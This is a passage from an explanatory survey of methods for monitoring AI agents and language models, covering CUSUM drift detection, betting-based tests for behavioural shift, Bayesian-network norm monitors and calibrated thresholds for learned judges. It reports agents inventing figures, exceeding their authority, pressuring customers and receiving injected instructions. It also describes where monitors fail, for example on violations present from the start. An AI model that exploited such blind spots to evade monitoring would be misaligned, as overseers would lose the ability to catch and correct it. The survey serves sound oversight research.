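The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but an agent's tasks often aren't. For example, one confusing product recall can produce dozens of similar requests and similar mistakes. CUSUM would count each mistake as independent evidence and might warn about a temporary cluster. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests monitoring instead for a change in how each observation depends on earlier ones, which requires a model of that dependence.

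The formula also requires the designer to know both rates. If the designer prepares for a rise to 3% but the rate rises only to 1.5%, the score falls by 0.0036 per task on average, so the monitor will warn only after an unlucky run of violations. The score falls on average for any new rate below about 1.8%. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on when agents can safely reuse remembered reasoning, points out that most analyses of a wrongly tuned CUSUM assume that the score still rises after the change. If the designer was wrong about the normal rate and it was really 2% all along, the score would climb without any change.

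For most agents, nobody knows what a failure will look like or can write down its probabilities. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, therefore replaces the ratio of probabilities with a measure of surprise. A small model, fitted only to successful runs, predicts measurements of the agent's next step, including its text, its uncertainty about its words and its tool calls. The monitor standardises the prediction error, subtracts a fixed allowance, and accumulates the result with CUSUM. It keeps separate totals for the three kinds of measurement and warns on the highest, so that averaging does not hide a change in one of them. Scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds. Dubey estimates that having a second language model judge every step costs more than running the agent.

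Accumulating evidence helps more when the run continues for longer after a failure begins. Dubey's monitor detected 9 percentage points more failures than a simpler monitor that judged each step separately when the run ended within three steps of the failure's onset, and 40 points more when at least nine steps remained. The record of normal behaviour was also specific to one model. A monitor fitted to one model and used on another raised a false alarm on 75% of healthy runs, and ranked failures no better than chance until Dubey refitted it.

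Sometimes there is no period of normal behaviour to use as a reference. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked models through long dialogues and found that their performance declined from the first turn, so the reference already included the decline. Even in dialogues constructed to remove this early decline and leave only a scheduled one, CUSUM with settings developed on GPT-4o mini detected only 6 of 18 declining dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with another.

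### Testing language models for a shift in behaviour

Recent work replaces the known rates with a betting strategy learned from the data. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses two situations. In the first, a company keeps training a model after its safety evaluation and wants to know whether anything else has changed. In the second, a regulator has certified a model and wants to check that the version behind the company's interface still behaves the same way.

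This test gives the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on how the two sets of scores differ, using a small neural network trained on all earlier batches to choose the bets. The test raises a warning if the gambler's wealth reaches 20. If the models behave identically, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Because this limit covers the whole sequence of batches, the auditor can check after every batch without adding false alarms, unlike with the rolling test in *Who Drifted*.

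Richter and colleagues took three models with safety training, including Llama 3 8B, and trained each further to undo that training, saving ten versions along the way. On Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of trials, using at most 2,000 answers per trial. Versions that had moved further needed fewer answers. When the two sets of answers came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm in less than 5% of trials.

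An auditor may not care about very small changes, so the test permits some distance between the two distributions, called the tolerance. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the change in toxicity they had measured when they altered only the settings for sampling words from the model. They then trained Llama 3 on five collections of ordinary language tasks, and the test flagged all five resulting models in every trial at low tolerances. One of the five, whose tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less. Someone writing a rule about risky training data would probably not have listed those tasks.

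The test needs access to the original model, and it compares answers to chosen prompts rather than monitoring ordinary use. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. Its monitor compares each new item in a single stream of text or images with a fixed set of earlier examples. To catch changes that begin late, it starts a new bet at every observation and adds up the wealth from all the bets. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) describes a similar, earlier method by Lorden, which starts a new test at every observation and stops when any one of them succeeds.

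Zhou and colleagues' guarantee on the time between false alarms becomes exact only as the set of examples grows, though 30 examples were enough in their experiments. A monitor that tracks one narrow feature detects changes in that feature quickly but misses others, while a broad measure covers more changes but detects each more slowly. Letting the gambler learn what to look for helps with this tradeoff. On three sets of real data, including notes from an AI system that writes up medical appointments, monitors that learned in this way detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate. The method assumes that observations are independent.

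### Unusual behaviour and wrong behaviour

The main objection to all these methods is that how rare a behaviour is does not show whether it is wrong. This is partly why Onnes preferred prescriptions to a model fitted to normal data.

Richter and colleagues' test raised warnings about an improvement. They compared Llama 3's translations with those of Aya 23, a model trained for many languages, after setting the tolerance to permit the change that better prompting would produce. The test detected a difference in nearly every trial after only 100 samples. Aya's translations were much better, scoring 0.297 on a standard measure of translation quality against Llama's 0.168. The test was working correctly, since it measures whether behaviour has changed, regardless of whether the change is welcome.

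The opposite error, missing bad behaviour because it looks normal, is harder to notice. If an agent has broken a rule in 3% of tasks since its first day, the monitor will not raise a warning, because the violations are part of the agent's normal record. A wrong answer can also look ordinary. When an agent in Dubey's study invented a figure, the monitor's score stayed flat because the step resembled any other step that reports a figure. On a separate benchmark, the monitor detected 51% of runs in which the agent exceeded its authority but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information. Dubey handles invented figures with a separate rule-based program that checks every number against the results the agent's tools returned.

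Defenders of these methods reply that a shift is a reason to investigate and doesn't by itself show that something is wrong. Richter and colleagues propose their test for deciding when to run a full evaluation, which would cost too much to repeat constantly. This is a good answer to the objection that harmless changes trigger warnings, provided that a warning leads to a review rather than an automatic stop. The answer is even stronger for a regulator that certified a particular model, because any change in the model's behaviour, even an improvement, is one that nobody has evaluated yet. Experiments are needed to show how often unusual inputs lead to errors.

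The reply does not address violations that were common from the start. When such a monitor raises no warning, this shows only that behaviour still resembles the record, so somebody has to check the record for violations before relying on it. The reply also does not address changes too isolated to shift the distribution. Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger.

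A reviewer who is warned of a shift also needs to know what changed. It may be the customers' requests, the agent, or the model that scores the agent's outputs, as the title of *Who Drifted* suggests. One version of Zhou and colleagues' monitor helps by having a language model propose concepts in ordinary words and betting on which of them have become more or less common. When the real change involved only a few such concepts, this version was the fastest they tested, and its warning described what had changed.

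## Comparing an output with a model of what is acceptable in context

A monitor fitted to a system's usual behaviour can't warn that this behaviour is unsuitable for the place where the system is used. *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023) addresses this problem. It returns to Onnes's example of a medical system whose recommendations are generally accurate but may conflict with one hospital's protocols, and adds that a fact about a single patient may also call for a different decision. Such constraints become clear only once the system is working in a particular place, so the developer can't test for them in advance.

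Onnes and colleagues follow Onnes's earlier proposal, in which people build a separate, readable model of the local norms and a monitor compares each of the system's outputs with it. They define a norm as a rule or principle that a particular community accepts at a particular time. This differs from a statistical pattern, although the two coincide once everyone follows the rule. The monitor needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so a hospital could use it on a product whose workings the hospital cannot inspect.

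A hospital could also write its norms as formal rules. Onnes and colleagues chose a probabilistic model because rule-based monitors do not account for uncertainty. For example, a protocol might favour observation for most patients with a certain test result but not forbid discharge.

### Bayesian networks and conflicting evidence

The model they chose is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow often runs from a cause to its effect, and a variable's table gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Together the tables determine the probability of every combination of values in the network, so software can calculate how observing one variable changes the probabilities of the others. *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1990) gives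 the example of Mr Holmes, who has a burglar alarm and a seismometer at home. A burglary or an earthquake can set off either device. The seismometer's table gives a 97% probability that it registers nothing when there is neither a burglar nor an earthquake, and a 1% probability when there is only a burglar. Anyone who doubts one of these numbers can find it and change it, which is not true of the weights in a neural network.

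One afternoon a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to report that the alarm is ringing, but the seismometer registers no vibration. Either a burglar or an earthquake would almost certainly have shaken it. The network still produces updated probabilities for both causes, with no sign that anything is wrong. Jensen and colleagues therefore defined a score for how badly a set of findings fit together:

conf(x, …, y) = log₂ [ P(x) × … × P(y) / P(x, …, y) ].

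The numerator is the probability that the findings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the denominator is the network's probability for the combination. A positive score means that the findings are less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. Mr Holmes's two findings score 4.5, so the combination is about 23 times less likely than if the alarm and the seismometer were unrelated.

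Adding more findings shrinks the numerator as well as the denominator, so a long record is not suspicious merely because it is long.

Jensen and colleagues tried the measure on the network for a hand muscle in MUNIN, a medical diagnostic system. They asked the expert who had built the model for a complete set of normal findings, which should have fitted together well. The set scored 23.3, and the measure showed that most of the conflict was in one part of the network. The expert then realised that one value should have been 540 microvolts, not 200. With the correct value, the score fell to −1.5.

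A high score can also come from a rare but genuine case. Suppose the alarm network includes floods, with a probability of one in 1,000. A flood would explain both of Mr Holmes's findings, but their score is still 4.5. To identify such cases, Jensen and colleagues check whether the findings raise the probability of some hypothesis by a factor larger than that of the conflict itself. Here the findings make a flood about 48 times more probable, which exceeds the conflict's factor of 23, so a flood could account for the conflict. When Mr Holmes sees heavy rain outside, the probability of a flood rises to 84%.

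A threshold of zero does not limit false alarms for this score. *Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 1991) gives a small example in which the model is correct and the score is still above zero 55% of the time, though most of those scores are only slightly positive. It also proves that, when the model is correct, the probability of a score above K is less than 2^−K. This limit on false alarms is 100% at a threshold of zero, 12.5% at 3 and 0.8% at 7, and calculating it requires no labelled cases. The proof assumes that cases occur as often as the model predicts. It would not cover an AI system that always gives its single most probable answer, because such a system produces some answers more often than the model predicts and others less often.

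### Removing the conflict among the inputs

Nielsen and Jensen (2006), in *On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants*, used the measure at a coal-fired power plant. Faults there were too rare to model, so the researchers fitted a network to 9,600 records of normal running. They then analysed a recording of a real fault without knowing when it had begun. The score stayed positive from observation 1,136 onwards, and the engineers confirmed that a coal pipe had become clogged between observations 1,100 and 1,144.

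Nielsen and Jensen also noted that if most of the readings agree strongly with one another, the total score is very negative, and a serious conflict involving a few readings may not be enough to make it positive. The total for any two groups of readings is the sum of the conflict within each group and the conflict between them.

This matters for monitoring an AI system, because the inputs form one group and the output the other. Conflict among the inputs may mean that a patient is unusual or that somebody mistyped a test result, but it doesn't show that the system responded badly. Onnes and colleagues therefore subtract it and keep only the conflict between the inputs and the output. They call the result IOconfl:

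IOconfl(o, i) = log [ P(o) × P(i) / P(o, i) ],

where o is the output and i is the whole set of inputs. They take all three probabilities from the norm model after fixing the known facts about the context, such as the hospital or the patient's age. Fixing these facts removes the influence of other settings, where a different output might be acceptable.

Suppose a system advises an emergency department whether to discharge, observe or admit each patient, on the basis of temperature and a blood marker for infection. The department's norm model gives these probabilities for patients who have someone to look after them at home:

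| Readings | Discharge | Observe | Admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fever, high marker | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fever, normal marker | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| No fever, high marker | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Fever and a high marker usually occur together. Suppose that each has a probability of 0.2 and that both occur in 16% of patients, four times as often as if they were unrelated. Fever with a normal marker then occurs in 4% of patients, a quarter as often as if they were unrelated. The two measures can disagree about the same recommendation:

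| Case | Conflict among inputs | IOconfl | Jensen's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and high marker, system recommends discharge | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Fever and normal marker, system recommends observation | +2 | −1 | +1 |

With a threshold of zero, a monitor using Jensen's measure would miss the doubtful discharge because the two inputs agree so well with each other. It would also warn about the recommendation to observe, which the norm model favours, because the readings are an unusual combination. A monitor using IOconfl would warn about the discharge but not about the recommendation to observe.

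### The default threshold and the dynamic threshold

Because P(o, i) equals P(i) × P(o|i), the probability of the inputs cancels and IOconfl simplifies to log [ P(o) / P(o|i) ]. It measures how much the inputs have lowered the probability of the output. Onnes and colleagues point out that a score above zero means only that the output has become less probable, and they doubt whether this is always enough to justify a warning.

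Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, in *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks*, a second paper from 2023, propose a different threshold. They assume that the AI system always gives the output it considers most probable. If there are r possible outputs, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 1/r. If the norm model agreed with the system, P(o|i) in the norm model would also be at least 1/r, and IOconfl could not exceed log(r × P(o)). A higher score therefore means that the two disagree, and Onnes and colleagues make this limit the threshold:

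warn if IOconfl(o, i) > log(r × P(o)).

They call the threshold dynamic because it depends on the output and the context. But the rule is simpler than it looks. Written out without the logarithms, the condition for a warning is

P(o) / P(o|i) > r × P(o).

Dividing both sides by P(o) and rearranging gives

P(o|i) < 1/r.

The prior probability of the output, P(o), cancels, so it does not affect whether the monitor warns. With three possible outputs, for example, the monitor warns whenever the norm model gives the system's output a probability below one third. Onnes and colleagues mention the 1/r condition when explaining their threshold, but then describe the threshold as adapting to P(o). The threshold does change with P(o), but the score changes by the same amount.

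Two cases from the emergency department show the difference between the thresholds, with logarithms to base 2:

| | No fever and high marker, system recommends discharge | Fever and normal marker, system recommends admission |
|---|---|---|
| P(o) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| P(o\|i) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| IOconfl | 0.26 | −1.00 |
| Default threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Warning with default threshold | Yes | No |
| Dynamic threshold | 0.85 | −1.74 |
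| Warning with dynamic threshold | No | Yes |

The dynamic threshold gives the more sensible result in both cases. Discharge became slightly less probable after the readings, but the norm model still gives it the highest probability, so staff would learn little from a warning. Admission became twice as probable, but the norm model gives observation a probability of 0.6, so the system's recommendation is worth checking.

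The context can change these verdicts even when the readings stay the same. If the patient lives alone and the hospital's protocol discourages sending such patients home, the norm model might give discharge a probability of 0.3 before the readings and 0.1 after them. A monitor would then warn about the discharge under either threshold. The system would still make the same recommendation, because nobody told it that the patient lives alone.

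### What remains of the conflict measure

Once P(o) cancels, the simplified rule compares P(o|i) with a fixed number. It no longer measures conflict, which would mean comparing a probability with what it would be if the findings were unrelated. A designer who wants the dynamic threshold can therefore leave out IOconfl and use P(o|i) directly.

The result is a likelihood score for the output, given the inputs and the context. This improves on the probability of the whole case because it doesn't depend on how rare the inputs are, but it still depends on how rare the output is. Suppose a hospital permits three treatments for a condition, using one in 80% of cases and the others in 10% each. If its doctors put those frequencies into the norm model, the monitor will warn about both of the less common treatments, although the protocol permits them. To avoid this, the probabilities would have to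 express how acceptable each treatment is, not how often doctors choose it. The probabilities themselves must therefore reflect the distinction between prescriptive and statistical norms, because a probability table has no separate place to record that something is rare but permitted.

The dynamic rule does guarantee that whenever the monitor raises a warning, the norm model gives another output a higher probability than the system's choice. This must be so because the rule only raises a warning when the choice has a probability below 1/r. The absence of a warning does not guarantee agreement, except when there are only two outputs. With three outputs, the monitor would not raise a warning if the norm model gave the system's choice 0.35 and another output 0.6. With twenty, it would not raise one if the probabilities were 0.06 and 0.9.

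The threshold also depends on how finely the designer divides the outputs. Splitting "admit" into "admit to a ward" and "admit to intensive care" would raise r from three to four and lower the threshold from 0.33 to 0.25. The monitor would then no longer warn about discharging a patient with fever and a high marker, even though the probability of that output would still be 0.3. A designer could avoid this by warning when the system's output is much less probable than the norm model's most probable output, but someone would still have to decide how large the difference must be.

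The reasoning behind 1/r depends on the norm model predicting outputs well enough that a difference between its prediction and the system's output is informative. Onnes and colleagues note that the norm model may rank a different output higher simply because it was not designed to predict outputs. A norm model that covers a few local rules and is vague about everything else could therefore trigger warnings where it has less information than the system.

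### The experiment on the CHILD network

Onnes and colleagues tested three monitors using CHILD as the norm model. CHILD is a Bayesian network for the preliminary diagnosis of congenital heart disease from what doctors report by telephone. Its makers built it by hand with medical experts at the Great Ormond Street Hospital for Sick Children in London. In the experiment, the inputs were four reports, about grunting, carbon dioxide, a chest X-ray and signs of enlargement on one side of the heart. The output was the disease, and the context was the baby's age group and whether the baby had been short of oxygen at birth.

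Onnes and colleagues simulated the AI system by removing the context and the remaining 13 variables from the norm model's network. The system and the norm model therefore differed only in the effect of the context. They found the system's most probable diagnosis for each of the 40 possible combinations of inputs and checked it in six contexts, which gave 240 cases.

| Monitor | Warnings in 240 cases |
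|---|---|
| Jensen's measure, threshold 0 | 28 |
| IOconfl, threshold 0 | 12 |
| IOconfl, dynamic threshold | 5 |

At least one monitor warned in 38 of the cases, but all three warned in only one. The totals imply that in 32 of the 38 cases, only one monitor warned. The monitors that warned less often therefore did not simply flag a subset of the cases flagged by the others. A hospital that replaced one monitor with another would send its doctors largely different cases to review.

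One set of reports, for which the system diagnosed Fallot (a combination of heart defects), shows why. The monitor with Jensen's measure warned in all six contexts, while the monitor with IOconfl and a threshold of zero warned in none. Jensen's measure is the sum of IOconfl and the conflict among the inputs, so the conflict must have been among the reports themselves. The monitor with the dynamic threshold warned in only one context, a baby in the youngest age group who had been short of oxygen at birth. IOconfl was not positive there, so the reports had not made Fallot less probable. The monitor warned because Fallot's probability was still below 1/r, as with the recommendation to admit in the emergency department.

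Onnes and colleagues conclude that doctors should question the diagnosis in that context. They also say the experiment cannot determine which monitor is better, because they had no correct answers to compare the warnings with. Judging the warnings would require a paediatric cardiologist and some assessment of the network's quality. The experiment shows that the choice of measure and threshold changes which cases a monitor flags.

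The 5 warnings in 240 cases do not mean that the monitor would warn about 2% of babies in a hospital, because the experiment counted every combination of inputs once in every context, however common it was. CHILD also represents what experts believe about diseases and their signs, not what a hospital permits. It was a reasonable way to test whether the monitors respond to context, but the experiment does not show how they would perform with a model built from real protocols.

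### Who would supply the norms

Onnes and colleagues planned to evaluate the measures with domain experts on realistic tasks, but their later work has concentrated on building the models. Renooij's *Publications*, a list that runs into 2026, includes two later papers with Onnes, both about constructing Bayesian networks. It includes no papers about further tests of IOconfl or its thresholds.

Bayesian networks are hard to build because their tables grow quickly. In the emergency department, the recommendation depends on two readings and on whether the patient lives alone. With two possible values for each, the table has eight rows. An expert has to supply two probabilities for each row, since the third follows from them, which makes 16 numbers in total. Adding four more yes-or-no facts would increase this to 256. The problem also arises outside monitoring, and *Approaches for Reducing Expert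 Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) treats it as a research topic in its own right.

Reusing parts is one way to reduce the work. *Extending Idioms for Bayesian Network Construction with Qualitative Constraints* (Onnes, Dastani and colleagues, 2024) formalises "idioms", small standard patterns of variables that a builder can combine into a larger network. It adds constraints to each idiom that describe how its variables should affect one another. For example, an expert might know that living alone makes discharge less acceptable without being able to say by how much.

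In *Maximum Entropy-Based Quantification for Probability Elicitation in Bayesian Networks*, Onnes and Renooij (2025) go further and let experts state whatever constraints they can. Their method fills in the remaining probabilities by choosing the most uncertain distribution that satisfies the constraints. If a doctor says only that observation should have a probability of at least 0.7 for a group of patients, the method assigns 0.7 to observation and 0.15 each to discharge and admission.

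This could cause problems if a hospital combined it with the dynamic threshold. Both values of 0.15 are below one third, so the monitor would warn about every discharge and every admission in that group, although the doctor had not distinguished between the two and may consider one of them acceptable. Onnes and Renooij intend the filled-in numbers as a starting point for experts to revise. A hospital would need to finish revising them before relying on the warnings, and it could start by showing its doctors which recommendations the monitor would flag.

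Onnes intends the people who work alongside the AI system to model its desirable behaviour themselves. The talk *User-centric Bayesian Network Construction for Hybrid Intelligence* (Onnes, 2025) described a method that would let them do this with little help from specialists in Bayesian networks. Utrecht University's *A.T. (Annet) Onnes MSc*, which describes the wider project, also lists laws, regulations and limited resources as sources of constraints, and says that human stakeholders should be able to update the constraints.

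Doctors can say how a disease usually presents and which treatment they would choose, but they may not have the authority to decide what their hospital permits, which can depend on management, budget and the law. A doctor and a manager may also give different probabilities for the same row of a table, and averaging them could produce a norm that neither accepts. The hospital therefore has to decide whose judgement each table represents and who must revise it when the protocol changes.

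## Scoring with a learned judge and fixing a permitted false-alarm rate

Some constraints that are easy to describe are hard to write as a formula. Suppose the company with the refund agent adds an instruction not to pressure customers into taking store credit when they are entitled to money. A formal rule can't check this, because the log of tool calls does not record pressure. A monitor that flags unusual behaviour would miss an agent that had always been pushy, and nobody could list every way of being pushy in a norm model. Yet most people could tell from a transcript whether the agent had pressured the customer. The company can ask people to label some transcripts and train a model to predict the labels, or it can give an existing language model the instruction and ask whether a transcript violates it.

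A learned judge of this kind turns a constraint written in words into a gap score. It can cover toxic language, dangerous advice and faulty reasoning, where Kekatos and colleagues' formal rules barely separated unsafe records from safe ones. However, the company has no explicit rule that defines what a given score means.

### Kinds of learned score

A safeguard classifier is a model trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. The widely used Llama Guard reads a conversation and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to "safe" can serve as the score. Many safeguard classifiers judge only finished text. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li et al., 2025) trains one to judge a response while the AI system is still writing it. The paper introduces FineHarm, a collection of 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for each token (a word or part of a word). The classifier scored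 above 0.95 on macro F1, which combines precision and detection rate, after reading on average the first 18% of a response.

A verifier of reasoning steps, or process reward model, estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct. Training one usually requires labelling every step, which is expensive.

A general language model can also act as the judge without being trained for the task. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, asked Claude Haiku 3.5 after each of an agent's tool calls to state the probability that the run so far was successful. When a policy changes, the operator only has to rewrite the question. The main drawback is cost, which depends on how much the judge reads. For a run of 20 messages with 500 tokens each, the judge reads 10,000 tokens if it reads each message once, and 105,000 if it rereads the run so far after every message.

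The wording of the question put to a judge can matter more than the judge's size. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested judges of several sizes on runs in which an attacker had injected instructions. Judges asked about the content of the messages had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.71 at every size. For questions about the agent's actions, the AUROC was 0.98 for a judge with 27 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 2 billion.

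A probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations. It adds very little computation because the model produces these activations anyway, but using it requires access to the model's internals. In preliminary experiments, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes did better than much larger language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024. Gao points out that activations are a fixed function of what the model has read, so an ideal judge with the same text could do at least as well. The advantage of a probe is that it can use some of the same information with little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes cascades in which a probe checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a language model that needs more computation. Such a cascade can keep most of the language model's performance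 while using little more computation than the probe alone.

The score that takes the least computation is the probability that the monitored model gave to each token as it wrote. A very improbable token suggests the model was unsure, but a model can also be confident and wrong.

### Why the scale does not supply a threshold

A learned score has no natural zero, unlike the robustness degree of a formal rule. If the score looks like a probability, a designer may be tempted to treat it as one and choose a threshold directly.

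Sadhuka and colleagues tested this approach on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They warned whenever the judge's estimated probability of success for a run fell below 0.4, treating this threshold as a 40% limit on the false-alarm rate, but the monitor flagged 60% of the successful runs. They also tried recalibrating the scores first, so that, for example, about 70% of runs with a score of 0.7 would succeed. This did not reliably keep false alarms within the limit either.

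Even with a perfectly calibrated judge, the false-alarm rate depends on how often good runs get low scores. Suppose the judge gives 200 of 1,000 runs a score of 0.6 and the other 800 a score of 0.975. Then 120 runs in the first group and 780 in the second are good, so a monitor that warns below 0.7 will flag 120 of the 900 good runs, or 13%. If the judge had given 0.6 to only 50 runs and 0.975 to the rest, the same threshold would flag about 3% of the good runs. The only way to find out how often good runs get low scores is to score some of them.

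Coarse scores also limit the choice of threshold. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had language models score emails and found only 10 or 11 distinct values in their answers. A threshold cannot separate emails with the same score, so the operator has about ten operating points to choose from. For Claude Sonnet 4, calibrating the threshold to limit false alarms cut the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but also cut the detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%. Rescaling the scores made no practical difference, because emails that shared a score before rescaling still shared one afterwards.

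### Fixing the false-alarm rate first

The usual way to choose a threshold for a learned score is to fix a permitted false-alarm rate, an approach that comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. With F for the false-alarm rate, D for the detection rate and α for the limit, the aim is to

maximise D subject to F ≤ α.

When a monitor uses a single score, moving the threshold to allow more warnings can only raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The best threshold is therefore the one that allows the most warnings without exceeding the permitted false-alarm rate.

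An operator can set the permitted false-alarm rate according to how many false alarms the available staff can handle. The refund agent completes 99,900 acceptable tasks a day, so a limit of 5% permits about 5,000 false alarms a day. A team that can handle only 500 needs a limit of 0.5%. This calculation does not require the base rate, which the company may not know. Setting the threshold also requires only acceptable cases, which are far easier to collect than violations.

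A limit on the false-alarm rate does not guarantee that the monitor will detect anything, since a monitor that never warns also meets it. One of Gao's monitors, which combined activations with visible features, had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64.2% of high-stakes inputs with its threshold set for a 5% limit, and 74.2% with it set for 10%. The main alternative weights each type of error by how serious it is, but *Imbalanced classification* (2020) notes that this requires the operator to know how serious each type is and does not by itself keep false alarms below a chosen level.

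### One threshold for a whole run

Schirmer and colleagues apply this idea to their monitor, which warns at the first step whose safety score falls below a single threshold. Whether it warns during a run therefore depends only on the run's lowest score, so they calibrate on whole runs, counting how many runs that ended safely would have triggered a warning at any step. The limit on false alarms then applies to the whole run and does not compound from step to step.

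Their first method for choosing the threshold is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced for a wider class of errors. For false alarms, it selects the highest threshold for which

(number of safe calibration runs flagged + 1) / (number of safe calibration runs + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 safe runs and a limit of 5%, the left-hand side is (flagged + 1)/200. The threshold may therefore flag at most 9 of the runs, since (9 + 1)/200 is exactly 5%.

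Suppose the ten lowest scores, one from each of ten safe runs, are 0.03, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.27. The threshold is then 0.27, because nine runs have a score below it. This works because a new safe run from the same source as the other 199 is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the runs are ranked by lowest score. The monitor flags the new run only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, which has a probability of 10/200. The extra 1 in the formula stands for the new run.

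### On average or with high probability

The 5% is an average over the random draw of both the new case and the calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A company that draws 199 unusually clean runs will set its threshold too high and have too many false alarms for as long as it uses that threshold. In the example, the true false-alarm rate would exceed 5% for 46% of possible calibration sets, and would exceed about 7.8% for one set in 20.

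In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated the same weakness in the common practice of choosing a threshold that flags no more than 5% of the acceptable cases in a sample. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, only about half of the classifiers had an actual false-alarm rate below 5%. Splitting the data into five parts and averaging the results did not help.

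Schirmer and colleagues' second method, from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021), offers a stronger guarantee. It uses the number of safe runs flagged to calculate an upper confidence bound, which the true false-alarm rate is unlikely to exceed. The monitor uses the highest threshold at which this bound is still within the limit. If the true rate were 5%, about 10 of the 199 safe runs should be flagged, and 4 or fewer would be flagged only 2.7% of the time. Flagging only 4 is therefore strong evidence that the true rate is below 5%. Flagging 5 would not give 95% confidence, because a true rate of 5% would produce 5 or fewer flags 6.4% of the time.

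| | Conformal risk control | Upper confidence bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe calibration runs it may flag | 9 of 199 | 4 of 199 |
| Threshold in the example | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| True false-alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | 46% | 2.7% |

The stronger guarantee makes the monitor less sensitive. Suppose the scores in an unsafe run are 0.92, 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09. The monitor warns at the third step with the conformal threshold, but not until the fourth with the stricter one. If the run had ended after the third step, the stricter monitor would have missed it.

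More data narrows the difference. With 1,999 safe runs, conformal risk control allows 99 to be flagged and the confidence bound allows 83. The choice also depends on how long a threshold stays in use. A company that recalibrates every week with fresh data will have some weeks above the limit and some below, so the average false-alarm rate describes its experience fairly well. A company that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year has more reason to use the confidence bound.

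The formula for the bound also affects which thresholds are allowed. The simplest one in Bates and colleagues' paper adds a fixed margin to the observed rate. With 199 runs and 95% confidence, this margin is 8.7 percentage points, so no threshold could meet a 5% limit, even one that flagged nothing. Schirmer and colleagues used the much tighter Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which would permit 3 flagged runs in the example. For yes-or-no errors such as false alarms, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial calculation, which would permit 4. Schirmer and colleagues' stricter monitor was therefore probably slightly less sensitive than it could have been.

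### How many safe cases a limit requires

Both methods need a minimum number of safe cases to set any threshold. With n safe cases and a false-alarm limit of α, conformal risk control requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. For the confidence bound, Tong and colleagues give the condition n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α), where δ is the permitted chance of exceeding the limit.

| Limit on false alarms | Safe cases needed, conformal | Safe cases needed, 95% confidence |
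|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At the minimum, the threshold equals the lowest score of any safe case, so the monitor detects only violations that score below it. The last row applies to the refund agent, whose monitor needed a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for about half of its warnings to be correct. To be 95% confident of that rate, the company would need almost 3,000 tasks known to be acceptable. It could avoid most of the labelling by drawing ordinary tasks at random and checking only those with the lowest scores, since these determine the threshold.

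The safe cases used for calibration must be independent, and there may be fewer of them than there are rows in the data. In one of Gao's tests, on agents that use business software through a web browser, the calibration data contained only 23 independent safe cases. That is too few to guarantee even a 10% limit on false alarms, so the monitor had no threshold and never warned. Gao did not report the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

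### Limiting a different error

An operator who worries more about missed violations than false alarms can instead limit the rate of missed violations. Tong and colleagues did this with data on mass killings by states, where 60 of 6,365 observations preceded the start of one. They found that an operator who accepted false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases could be 90% confident of missing no more than about 20% of the killings.

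Schirmer and colleagues' methods can also limit missed violations by using the lowest threshold that keeps misses among unsafe calibration runs within a set limit. The limit held in their experiment, but keeping misses rare produced many false alarms. This version needs labelled violations, so it may be impossible to calibrate for rare ones.

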